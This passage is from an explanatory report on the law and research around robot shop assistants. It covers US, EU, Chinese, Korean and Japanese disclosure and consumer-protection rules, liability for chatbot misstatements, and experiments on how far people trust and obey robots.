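| Maine § 1500-DD | Notice probably unnecessary for sighted customers | Clear notice that it isn't human | Unfair Trade Practices Act |
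| California AB 1609, for large firms | No notice to sighted customers; perhaps access to a human | Spoken notice; perhaps access to a human | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |
| Utah § 13-77-103 | Disclosure on a clear question | Disclosure on a clear question | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Outside, unless it influences a decision such as a loan | The same | Attorney general, under the state's consumer protection act |
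| Synthetic performer laws | Outside the laws | Outside the laws | Not applicable |

### When a person takes over

Maine's law targets a customer's false belief that she is dealing with a human being. If she asks the android a hard question about induction hobs and an operator in another building answers through it, she is dealing with a human being for that minute. The prescribed notice would then mislead her, just as "I am a robot" would.

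The other definitions also depend on how much a person is involved. Utah's covers only output that a system generates "with limited or no human oversight", so a robot might fall outside the law if an operator approved every reply. AB 1609 covers AI systems, and a microphone that a person speaks through isn't one. ABTL pointed out that even for online bots, nobody had settled what "substantially all" or "the result of a person" means. A robot that ran by itself in the morning and had human help in the afternoon could move in and out of these laws without any change that a customer could see.

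The humanoid's customers assume that only software is listening, and none of these state laws requires the trader to correct them. Legislators were worried about machines that pose as people, so more general law has to cover a person who poses as a machine.

### Deception under the FTC Act

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in trade, whatever technology a business uses. To be deceptive, a practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point. Under the FTC's policy statement, a point is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product. If the practice is aimed mainly at a particular group, the FTC judges what is reasonable from that group's perspective.

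Materiality is a useful way to distinguish the pan seller's falsehoods. Few people will buy a wok because the robot says it loves it, and Hartzog expects some misleading robot talk to count as puffery, the exaggeration that the law allows in sales. A claim that a coating lasts ten years when it lasts two bears directly on the purchase. Hartzog also mentions that advertisers must have adequate evidence for their product claims before they make them. This requirement is hard to meet when a robot uses a language model, which composes claims as it speaks, because the trader can't check a newly generated figure before the customer hears it.

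DLA Piper thinks the FTC Act requires businesses to disclose a chatbot only if its presence is both unexpected and material. A humanoid in plain view is hardly unexpected, but the android is, so a trader that doesn't disclose it is taking a risk. The FTC would still have to show that the truth was likely to affect what customers did. State laws like Maine's are stricter on this point because they don't require proof of materiality.

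Whether the robot must disclose that it favours a brand is a harder question. Customers expect shop staff to push the shop's goods, and the FTC doesn't treat every useful fact that a seller leaves out as a deception. But the imaginary robot asks about the customer's family, diet and budget, and then presents one pan as the answer. If the trader's instruction had settled the brand before she answered, the robot has misled her about how it chose, and that could easily affect whether she follows the advice.

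The FTC's guidelines for social media influencers are a precedent of sorts for requiring a shop robot to disclose interests. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2026) explains that influencers must reveal any "material connection" with a brand, such as payment or free products, so that consumers can take it into account. If a pan maker paid the shop for the robot's recommendations, the case for the same rule would be strong. It would be weaker if the shop just earned more on that maker's pans, since customers know that shops prefer to sell profitable goods.

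Using a hidden operator might also be deceptive. Hartzog compares this with pretexting, which the FTC treats as deceptive. A pretexter might, for example, pose as a bank's account holder to get that person's financial details. An operator who listens through a robot also gets information by seeming to be something people will more readily confide in. The comparison is closest where the trader uses the robot to draw out personal details, and much weaker where the operator steps in only to explain induction hobs.

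### Unfair pressure

Deception law does little about a robot that tells the truth at a well-chosen moment. Suppose a robot's camera detects that a shopper is hesitating, and the robot says that only two pans are left. If there are twenty, the claim is deceptive, like the fake scarcity that Dickinson describes on shopping websites. If there are two, the FTC would have to rely on its power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

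The FTC has used this power against sales tactics before. Hartzog describes a dance studio whose teams of salesmen wouldn't let customers leave the room until they signed. The agency's examples include a seller who takes a household appliance apart for "inspection" and won't put it back together until the owner buys a service contract. In its policy on unfairness, the agency says it means to stop sellers from exploiting "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", not to second-guess consumers' choices.

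A customer can walk away from a robot that reads her mood from her face, and the harm may be only the price of a pan she didn't need. But the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and robots in a hundred shops meet many customers. Whether customers can reasonably avoid the pressure may depend on whether they know the robot is reading their moods. The FTC has already treated secret data collection by spyware as unfair, partly because people can't avoid data collection they don't know about.

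Dickinson would probably be wary of going this far. He sees consumer law as a bargain in which sellers must be honest and buyers must look after themselves, and he worries that vague bans on "manipulation" will cover truthful offers that are merely very persuasive. His objection is fair against a ban on charming robots, but weaker against a rule on hidden cameras, because a customer can't guard against a camera she doesn't know about.

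Hartzog admits that persuasive robots, which he calls "nudgebots", are the murkiest area for the FTC. In his example, a family has grown fond of its robot vacuum cleaner, Rocco, over the years. One day Rocco coughs and tells its owner that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Hartzog asks whether the maker should have to disclose that it designed Rocco to form attachments, and whether a robot sales assistant should have to disclose that its cuteness is a tool for extracting information. He leaves both questions open.

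He is more confident that the FTC should answer them. He argues that it should take the lead on consumer robots because Congress gave it a deliberately broad mandate. The agency moved from print advertising to radio and then to television without needing a new law each time. It can also act against design choices, such as misleading default settings, and against companies that supply others with the means to deceive. In the pan seller's case, that could mean acting against the firm that built a mood-reading tool for shops as well as the shop that switched it on.

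The FTC's existing rules on disclosures suit a talking robot. The agency looks at whether a notice is prominent, easy to understand, placed where people will look and close to the claim it qualifies. Hartzog points out that a robot can sense the context and give the notice just when it is needed. The robot selling pans could mention its preferred brand as it recommends the pan, which would be much better than a sign at the entrance.

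Kaminski (2015), in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, finds Hartzog's guide to FTC law extremely useful but thinks that robots will need many regulators and that naming one as the best could be counterproductive. Hartzog also wants the FTC to cooperate with other agencies, so they differ mostly in emphasis. Shops are subject to state law as well as the federal rule. Dickinson notes that state statutes on deceptive practices and the common law of fraud also prohibit material misrepresentations, so a misled buyer doesn't have to wait for federal regulators to act.

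### Who answers for what the robot says

For every statute that Utah's consumer protection division enforces, section 13-77-102 rules out the defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. So a trader can't defend itself by arguing that it never told the robot to say that a coating lasts ten years.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that ruled this out, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The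 tribunal rejected this argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

The Air Canada ruling comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, so it doesn't bind American courts. Its reasoning would easily apply to a shop, where a robot is at least as much a part of the trader's business as a chatbot is part of a website. A trader whose robot misstated a figure printed correctly on the pan's label would be in much the same position as Air Canada, whose chatbot contradicted its correct web page.

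The customer would have more trouble than Moffatt proving what was said. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but someone who asks a shop robot about a pan's coating has only their memory of the conversation. Any recording would belong to the trader.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. As of September 2026, pre-emption of state AI laws had only been proposed in drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June proposal by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the proposal would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A rule about what a shop tells its customers concerns the use of a model,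 not its development, so Maine's and Utah's laws would have a good chance of surviving.

The Senate draft sounds broader. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. How much of Maine's or Utah's law it would override depends on how the final text defines a state AI law. DLA Piper expects the FTC Act's ban on deception to apply even if state AI rules are overridden, so inventing a figure for a non-stick coating would still be unlawful. It is less certain that an android would still have to disclose that it is a machine.

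## What must a humanoid seller disclose in Europe and East Asia?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Unlike California's bot law, this rule isn't limited to online accounts. The article doesn't mention shops or humanoids, but the guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) list "(humanoid) robots" among the systems the article covers.

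The European Commission approved the English text of its AI transparency guidelines on 20 July. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was last updated on 5 November. It describes the guidelines as adopted, offers them in 23 languages and announces no substantive change since July. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

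### Who has to build it in

The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For the imaginary pan seller, the robot's maker is the provider and the trader is the deployer. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design the robot so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A Chinese maker that sells robots in Europe has the same duty as a European one. Neither can leave the notice to shops, because the European Commission expects it to work whoever deploys the robot.

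A trader can become a provider, though. The Commission gives the example of a company that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name. A European trader that refined a model for its shops, as ASD plans to, and put its own brand on the robot would take on the maker's duty. A trader that only gave the robot a staff badge and told it which pan to favour probably wouldn't.

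The duty covers any two-way exchange, however short, including one that the robot starts. A humanoid that calls out to passers-by and answers their questions is therefore covered. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, also reads the article as covering AI inside physical objects such as care robots. The duty does not cover AI recommender systems, so a screen that only ranks pans needs no notice under Article 50(1), but a robot that talks a customer through the same ranking may need one. A Galbot filling orders in a closed pharmacy at night has no customers present to inform.

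Calling a shop a testing ground, as ASD's chairman does, doesn't exempt a company from the duty. The Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but these robots also sell pans. Its exemption for testing before a product goes on the market doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

### What the robot has to say

Each person must receive the notice by the time they first interact with the robot. Robots as busy as ASD's would have to inform tens of thousands of people within days, but each notice can be brief. The European Commission suggests "This is an AI-powered assistant", which takes about two seconds to say.

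The provider can choose another method, but the Commission rules out several as insufficient on their own:

- A distinctive tone may help people recognise the machine, particularly if they can't see well, but it can't replace an explicit notice.
- The word "assistant" is ambiguous without "AI", since shops have human assistants too. Chery's title for its robot Mornine, "Intelligent Sales Consultant", looks no better.
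- A statement that the system "uses LLMs" (large language models) names the technology without telling the customer what it means for her.
- Terms and conditions don't count, because people often don't read them. A general notice that a website's services use AI doesn't count either, and a sign on the shop door saying the same would presumably fail for the same reason.

The notice must also be accessible to the people likely to meet the robot. In a shop, these include blind customers, who can't read a badge, and deaf customers, who can't hear an announcement. The safest design is therefore a spoken sentence and a clear label on the robot's body. If children may use the robot, the wording must be simple enough for them to understand.

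One prominent notice will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those involving financial or health advice, so a car showroom robot that discusses monthly payments for half an hour might have to repeat the notice. The Commission also mentions conversations with children and elderly people, but repeating the notice in a 90-second conversation about pans would seem excessive.

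The robot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks about its nature or about the origin of the conversation. Utah's rule requires the question to be clear and unambiguous, but the Commission also expects disclosure when the conversation suggests that someone is confused. For example, a customer who tells a jointed humanoid that it must be tired after standing all day is probably joking. She may be sincere if the seller is an android, and the android should correct her.

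A code of practice helps companies show that they label AI-generated content properly, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* let companies whose systems talk to people work out adequate measures for themselves. A robot maker therefore has no standard script that is sure to meet its duty.

### Whom the robot works for

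The European Commission wants AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and to name the person they act for. It uses the term for systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings, negotiating contracts or executing purchases. Naming the person goes beyond identity disclosure and resembles interest disclosure.

It is unclear whether the pan-selling robot is an agent. In ASD's stores, the robot recommends a pan and human staff help close the sale, so it performs rather few tasks of the kind the Commission lists. A robot that took the order and the payment would come much closer to being an agent.

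Even if the rule applies, "I work for this shop" would probably satisfy it, and most customers would have guessed that. The robot wouldn't have to add that a pan maker pays for its recommendations, or that its developers train it to maximise code scans. The rule is more useful when the robot acts for someone other than the shop, for example when a manufacturer places its own robot in a department store.

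The legal basis for this extra duty is also rather weak. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission derives the rest from the need for accountability when people delegate authority to machines. That aim is sensible, but a court could find that the duty goes beyond what the legislators wrote.

### A person behind the robot

When people and software share a conversation, the European Commission worries that companies will point to a human supervisor to avoid giving the notice. The duty applies even if a person may step in or check the output. If a service mixes human and AI answers, the company must disclose the ones that AI generated, except those that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the customer's main conversation partners.

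Whether the pan seller must disclose that it is an AI system depends on what its remote operator does. If the operator only listens in and waits for trouble, the robot must still disclose it. If the operator reads every draft reply, corrects it where necessary and sends it, the customer is really talking to the operator, and the duty no longer applies. One person probably couldn't properly review the replies of ten robots at once, so a trader that wanted to rely on this exception would need a lot of operators.

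Article 50 requires disclosure of AI, so it doesn't cover a human operator who speaks in her own words through the robot. The drama student in the Osaka bakery, who was told not to admit to being human, wouldn't have broken Article 50(1). A customer who confides in an operator, believing she is talking to a machine, has to rely on data protection and consumer law instead.

A single announcement at the start works badly when a conversation alternates between the AI and a human operator. The Commission recommends spoken reminders in longer conversations, particularly when the role of the AI system changes. A robot could say "A colleague will answer that" when the operator takes over, and "You're talking to the AI again" afterwards. Article 50 supports only the second reminder, although a customer about to discuss her debts would want to know that a person had taken over.

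### When is it obvious?

A provider doesn't need to build in a notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI system. Whether this exception applies is the most important question for a humanoid seller, and the guidance on it is mixed.

The Act applies the test from the viewpoint of someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law. According to the European Commission, the provider first works out who is likely to meet the system, including people it isn't aimed at. For a robot in a shop, that is the general public. The provider then considers how observant an average member of this audience is, and must expect less if children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to be part of it. Finally, it considers whether such a person would realise that she was dealing with AI. The Commission wants the exception read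 strictly, so that it covers only cases with "almost no doubt left", and the provider has to show that its robot qualifies.

Here is how the Commission's factors apply to the two versions of the pan seller:

| Factor | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mechanical parts | Joints on show, which favours the exception | Hidden under skin and clothes |
| Likeness to the real thing | Slight, which favours the exception | Close, which counts against it |
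| Voice | Natural, which counts against it | Natural, which counts against it |
| Conversation | Personal questions about family and diet count against it | The same |
| Audience | The general public, which counts against it | The same |

An android shop assistant clearly requires the notice. One of the Commission's examples is a robotic pet that looks very much like a real animal, and its maker can't rely on the exception. The same reasoning applies to an android that looks very much like a person.

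Even so, the notice may come too late for a customer who has already crossed the shop because she mistook the android for a member of staff. Article 50(1) requires the notice at the first interaction. Seeing the android from a distance probably isn't an interaction, but if it calls to her and she answers, that is one.

It is harder to decide whether the exception covers the humanoid. The guidelines list visible mechanical parts as a reason to find the interaction obvious, which seems to describe this robot exactly. But they also say that a provider can't rely on the exception if the system is open to a public that includes vulnerable people "for whom the interaction is less obvious", such as children, the elderly, people with disabilities and people who know little about AI.

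This could mean that the exception never applies when the audience includes children or elderly people. Hardly any shop robot could then qualify, and visible joints would matter only in places closed to the public. It could also mean that the provider loses the exception only if those people would actually find it harder to recognise the robot as a machine.

The Commission's examples support the second reading. It accepts that AI that only operates a home appliance is obvious, although children and elderly people live in homes. It accepts the same of computer-controlled characters in single-player games, provided vulnerable players can tell what they are. A seven-year-old can probably tell a jointed plastic robot from a human shop assistant as well as an adult can.

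A blind customer can't see the robot's joints, so the pan seller would probably need the notice even on the more lenient reading. Its voice may matter more than its body here, so a maker that wanted to use the exception would do better to give the robot a plainly synthetic voice than to expose more of its joints.

It is also unclear what has to be obvious. The Act refers to interacting with an AI system, not with a machine. If teleoperated sellers become common, a customer who can see that the seller is a robot could still doubt whether an AI or a person is answering. The Commission doesn't discuss this, and seems to assume that anyone who recognises the machine also recognises the AI.

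A maker that successfully relied on the exception would also avoid the duties to answer questions about the robot's nature and to name its principal, because both are interpretations of Article 50(1) and the exception removes the obligation in that paragraph. A more obviously mechanical seller would therefore have to tell customers less about whom it serves, even though they might be just as wrong about that.

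Two other parts of Article 50 could still require a notice. One is Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect. The Commission exempts live output if marking isn't technically feasible, nobody records or stores the output, and the people exposed to it know that it is AI-generated. A maker that used this exemption for a robot's speech might therefore need to give some kind of notice. The exemption wouldn't apply if the trader kept recordings to train a better model.

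Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, which include AI-generated audio that resembles an existing person and falsely seems authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. An android's synthetic human voice might therefore qualify, though its body isn't an image or a recording. If the voice does qualify, the trader would have its own duty to disclose.

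### Cameras that read moods

The pan seller also reads customers' moods from their faces. Article 50(3) requires the deployer, here the trader, to tell everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The Act defines such a system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces. A robot that inferred a customer's hesitation from her words would fall outside the definition.

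This duty has no exception for what is obvious, so it applies to both the humanoid and the android. The European Commission says the form of the notice may have to suit the setting, and it includes brick-and-mortar stores among such settings. In one of its examples, an exhibition room has a visible notice at every entrance because cameras sort visitors into age groups. Sorting people by traits such as age or sex generally requires a notice under the same paragraph. The pan seller would have to give one if it guessed a customer's age from her face before choosing a pan.

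The notice doesn't have to explain why the system is operating. A trader could disclose on a sign that the robot recognises emotions without adding that it does so to time its sales pitch. The trader would also need to comply with EU data protection law, which requires more information about the use of personal data.

Emotion recognition is also "high-risk" under the Act, which brings further safeguards, but these are delayed. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that penalties for high-risk systems are on hold, while Article 50 already applies. For now, the trader has to put up the sign but won't face penalties for missing the safeguards. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop is a workplace for its staff, so the trader should make sure the robot doesn't read their faces as well.

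### Manipulation and the price of a pan

A robot that complies with Article 50 may still be unlawful under Article 5 of the Act. One of that article's bans covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

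Selling a customer a pan she doesn't need is unlikely to meet that threshold. A robot that detected a customer's money worries and used them to push her into a car loan she couldn't repay might well meet it. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but Article 5 probably won't affect most small sales.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has no such threshold. It bans misleading and aggressive selling to consumers in any medium. A false figure for how long a coating lasts is a misleading statement about a main characteristic of the product, even if nobody told the robot to give it. The European Commission says that duties to inform consumers apply even where the AI is obvious, so a humanoid that is exempt from Article 50(1) is still subject to them.

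It is less clear how the directive applies to the hidden instruction to favour one brand. The directive also bans omitting material information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The customer could argue, as under the FTC Act, that the omission misled her about how the robot chose, and the trader could again reply that everybody expects shops to promote some goods over others.

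She would have a clearer case online. The directive specifically bans undisclosed paid placement in online search results, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Neither rule covers a robot that recommends a pan in a shop, even if its software ranks products the same way.

The directive's rules on aggressive selling may not do much to stop a robot from timing a true statement to influence a customer. They cover harassment, coercion and undue influence, and one factor is whether the trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent death in the family would qualify, but hesitation over buying a wok probably wouldn't. A robot may therefore be within the law if it waits until a customer looks doubtful before saying, truthfully, that only two woks are left.

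### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. A robot maker with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, while a shop with a turnover of €2 million that fails to disclose its mood-reading camera could be fined up to €60,000.

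National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office takes over when one company provides both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it. Only one of Mornine's two models is Chery's own, so the supervising authority could depend on which model generates the robot's speech.

According to the European Commission, the notice duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to all robots, including those already on the market. Existing generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the separate duty to mark their output, and that grace period has ended.

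### China

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, may not cover robot sellers. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They expressly exclude "intelligent customer service" that involves no such interaction.

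The measures therefore don't cover an ordinary shop robot, such as one that has a 90-second conversation with a customer about pans. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, regards continuity as the key distinction and says that a one-off customer service dialogue isn't covered.

The measures might still cover some robot sellers. If one of the robots that ASD plans to send into residential compounds visited the same place every week, remembered a lonely resident and asked about her health before mentioning her old pans, it would be offering something close to ongoing emotional interaction. The measures don't set a number of conversations after which customer service becomes companionship. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definitions need improvement and that it should be clearer which companies the rules apply to.

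A robot that did fall under the measures would have quite demanding duties. The full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, sets them out:

- The provider must tell users that they are interacting with AI and not with a natural person.
- It may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Han Kun takes this to include improper steering of purchases.
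- It may not use sensitive personal information from conversations to train models without the user's separate consent, unless another law allows it.
- When a user asks to end the conversation, the service must stop promptly and may not keep her there by talking on.

The last of these and the ban on manipulation would suit any robot salesperson, but the measures apply them only to machines that offer emotional company. The fines are small by European standards. A serious breach can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if it harms someone's life or health. The highest fine is well below the price of one Mornine, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

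China's older rules are more likely to apply to the pan seller. Latham & Watkins note that the Generative AI Regulation of 2023 applies generally to generative AI services for the public, and that the rules on synthetic content require labels. Under the labelling measures in force since September 2025, a label on AI-generated audio can be a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound signal. The European Commission wouldn't accept a sound signal alone. The Chinese measures address providers of internet information services, so they may not cover all speech from a robot's loudspeaker, but they probably cover a robot whose words come from a language model in the cloud.

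Physical robots raise other concerns for Chinese regulators. China's 2026 standards system for humanoids covers matters such as collisions and emergency stops. Han Kun observe that many current robots look clearly different from people, and doubt that a body by itself makes a machine more emotionally persuasive. They worry more about always-on sensors. China's personal information law applies to these, but Han Kun find that it lacks practical guidance for a machine that constantly records the people around it, including passers-by.

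A draft regulation on "digital virtual humans", such as a computer-generated presenter on a shop's screen, would require a prominent label for as long as the figure is on display. Because the draft deals with virtual figures, an android standing next to the screen would apparently need no such label, although customers would be more likely to mistake it for a person.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, comes closer to a general rule. Article 31 requires businesses that offer products or services using generative AI to tell users so in advance. This covers a robot seller that runs on a language model, whether or not it looks human. The article leaves exceptions to a presidential decree, so the maker of a seller that is obviously a robot would have to check whether one applies.

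It is unclear who counts as a "user" in a shop. If the trader offers the robot's advice as a service, the customer is a user and should get the notice. If the trader is instead the user of a machine it bought, the maker might only have to inform the trader. The first reading seems better for a robot that talks directly to shoppers, and under it the Act covers the pan seller. The maximum fine for failing to give the notice is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

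Japan has no comparable duty. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025, which sets no fines, asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government's guidelines for AI businesses recommend telling people when AI is in use, but they are voluntary. So a humanoid or an android in a Japanese convenience store would not have to identify itself as a machine. Japanese law against misleading descriptions of goods would still apply to what either robot said about a pan.

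## Do people trust and obey robots more than screens or human staff?

Laboratory experiments suggest that customers won't ignore a robot seller, and that its disclosure duties therefore matter, although robots influence people less than one might fear. On average, adults rely on machines about as much as on people who do the job equally well, and they resist a robot's nagging much better than a person's. They seem somewhat more likely to do what a robot asks if it is in the room than if it is on a screen.

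Trust is mostly a matter of what people say about a robot, while compliance is what they do when it asks for something, and the two don't always match. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the robotics professor Goldie Nejat describes older people who complied with all of a robot's requests and then told the researchers, "I enjoyed it, but the robot's not for me." A trader that only surveyed its customers could therefore underestimate how much its robot influences them.

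### Machines and people who do the same job

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies from 2003 to 2024. Each study compared people's responses to a human and to a machine that performed equally well. The machines included chatbots, virtual characters and robots, and in some studies a hidden person operated the machine.

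The table gives the results as effect sizes (Hedges' g), which express the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means the machine scored lower than the human.

| What the studies measured | Effect size | 95% confidence interval | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the partner or taking a risk on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
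| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Adapting to the partner, including taking its advice | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Revealing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Finding the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Finding the partner likeable | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Moral behaviour and guilt towards the partner | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |

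So people thought less of the machines but relied on them just as much. The result for stated trust is less certain, because findings varied widely between studies and people may trust machines slightly less. The row that includes advice also covers different behaviour, such as moving in time with a partner, so we can't use it to judge exactly how readily a customer would follow advice about a pan.

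Robots scored lower than virtual characters on competence, with a gap from humans of −0.67 for machines with a physical body and −0.23 for those without one. In service encounters, people also liked machines less than human staff (−0.59), and in three studies they thought machines much less committed to meeting customers' needs (−0.87). It would be sensible to doubt a robot that works for a shop in this way, but the doubt may not last in a real conversation. Ratings of this general kind, which also cover empathy and rapport, were lower for machines when people imagined the encounter from a written description, but not when they dealt with a partner in real time.

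If the results on personal information apply in a shop, customers will tell the robot selling pans about as much as they would tell a clerk. But people feel less guilt towards machines, so a customer may find it easier to leave without buying after a robot has spent ten minutes helping her than after a person has.

All this assumes the machine does the job as well as the human. A robot that keeps mishearing customers would presumably do worse, and one that knows the stock better than a new employee might do better.

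### When a robot insists

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people would continue a tedious task because a coach told them to. Participants searched blurry radar images for military vehicles, supposedly to practise for a test, though there was no test. Each time they asked to move on to the test, the coach told them to keep practising, in words adapted from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. They could comply or ask again, and the fifth request ended the practice.

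The coach was either a woman or one of three robots, and all followed the same script. The robots were Nao, a small humanoid; Baxter, a humanoid about 1.8 metres tall; and a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, with a new shell and a camera on top. The first study had 60 participants from an American university campus, and the second had 91 US Air Force cadets. The table shows the average time between the first request and the fifth.

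| Coach | Campus participants | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | Not tested | 7.8 minutes |

People kept practising two to three times as long for a human coach as for a robot. Cadets, who are used to taking orders, were no more obedient to robots than the campus participants were. Ten minutes is still a long time to keep practising after asking to stop, but nobody practised without a coach, so it isn't clear how much of that time was due to the robots. The participants also expected a test, which gave them a reason to continue. A shopper has no such reason to stay and is free to leave.

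Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that a robot was less persuasive when it was in charge. They had expected it to be more persuasive, as people in charge usually are. According to the University of Toronto's *humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, 32 volunteers did tasks with the robot Pepper, such as memorising a sequence of items. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper ran the experiment with no human in the room. For the others, Saunderson ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper.

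Popular Science reports that the robot Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a helper, judging by how much it changed people's answers. When Pepper was in charge, the figure fell to about 45% for women and 25% for men, but with only 16 people in each condition, the difference between men and women could easily be chance. Saunderson suggests that people don't accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or that some of the men felt threatened by it.

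A simpler possible explanation is that the helper had a human experimenter to vouch for it and the robot in charge did not. Under either explanation, the more persuasive robot would be the one that seems less like a salesperson. If the experimenter's support made the difference, a robot that works beside human staff, as in the ASD cookware stores, may be more persuasive than one that runs a shop alone. If authority made the difference, a robot that acts as a "shopping buddy" may sell more than one that acts as an expert.

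Other research suggests that robots are bad at giving orders. Jois and Wagner (2021) found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot than from a human. The robot Pepper was less persuasive when it took money away for wrong answers than when it offered money for right ones. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* mentions that many people ignored a robot that told them off for using their phones while walking.

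Emotional appeals seem to work better. They were the most effective strategy in an earlier study by Saunderson, described in Popular Science. A robot might say, for example, that it would be sad if the person didn't help. Participants knew the robot had no such feelings but were still more likely to help it.

### Social pressure and information

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people judging the lengths of lines will give an obviously wrong answer if everyone else in the group has just given it. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated his experiment with small Nao robots as the group. Adults went along with a group of humans but not with the robots.

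Children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' wrong answers. Digital Trends, which gives the sample as 43 children and three robots, reports instead that 74% of the children gave the robots' answer, which would be a much stronger result. Vollmer and colleagues warn that people could misuse this influence on the young and vulnerable. A single robot in a shop can't create group pressure, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about robots that sell drinks or toys, which children may buy for themselves.

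Robots can influence adults too. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) explain that people go along with others either because they want to be accepted or because they think the others know better. In earlier research that the paper reviews, humans had more influence than robots when people wanted to be accepted, but humans, robots and computers had about equal influence when people were looking for information. Some studies have also found that adults conform to robots.

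This distinction explains results that otherwise seem to conflict. Haring's robots repeated that people should continue, without offering new information, and people soon stopped listening. The studies that Zhou and colleagues combined often gave people a reason to rely on the machine's abilities. A customer can't judge how long a non-stick coating will last just by looking, as she could judge which of two lines is longer, so she is more likely to be influenced by a robot's claim about the coating than by its insistence that she buy the pan.

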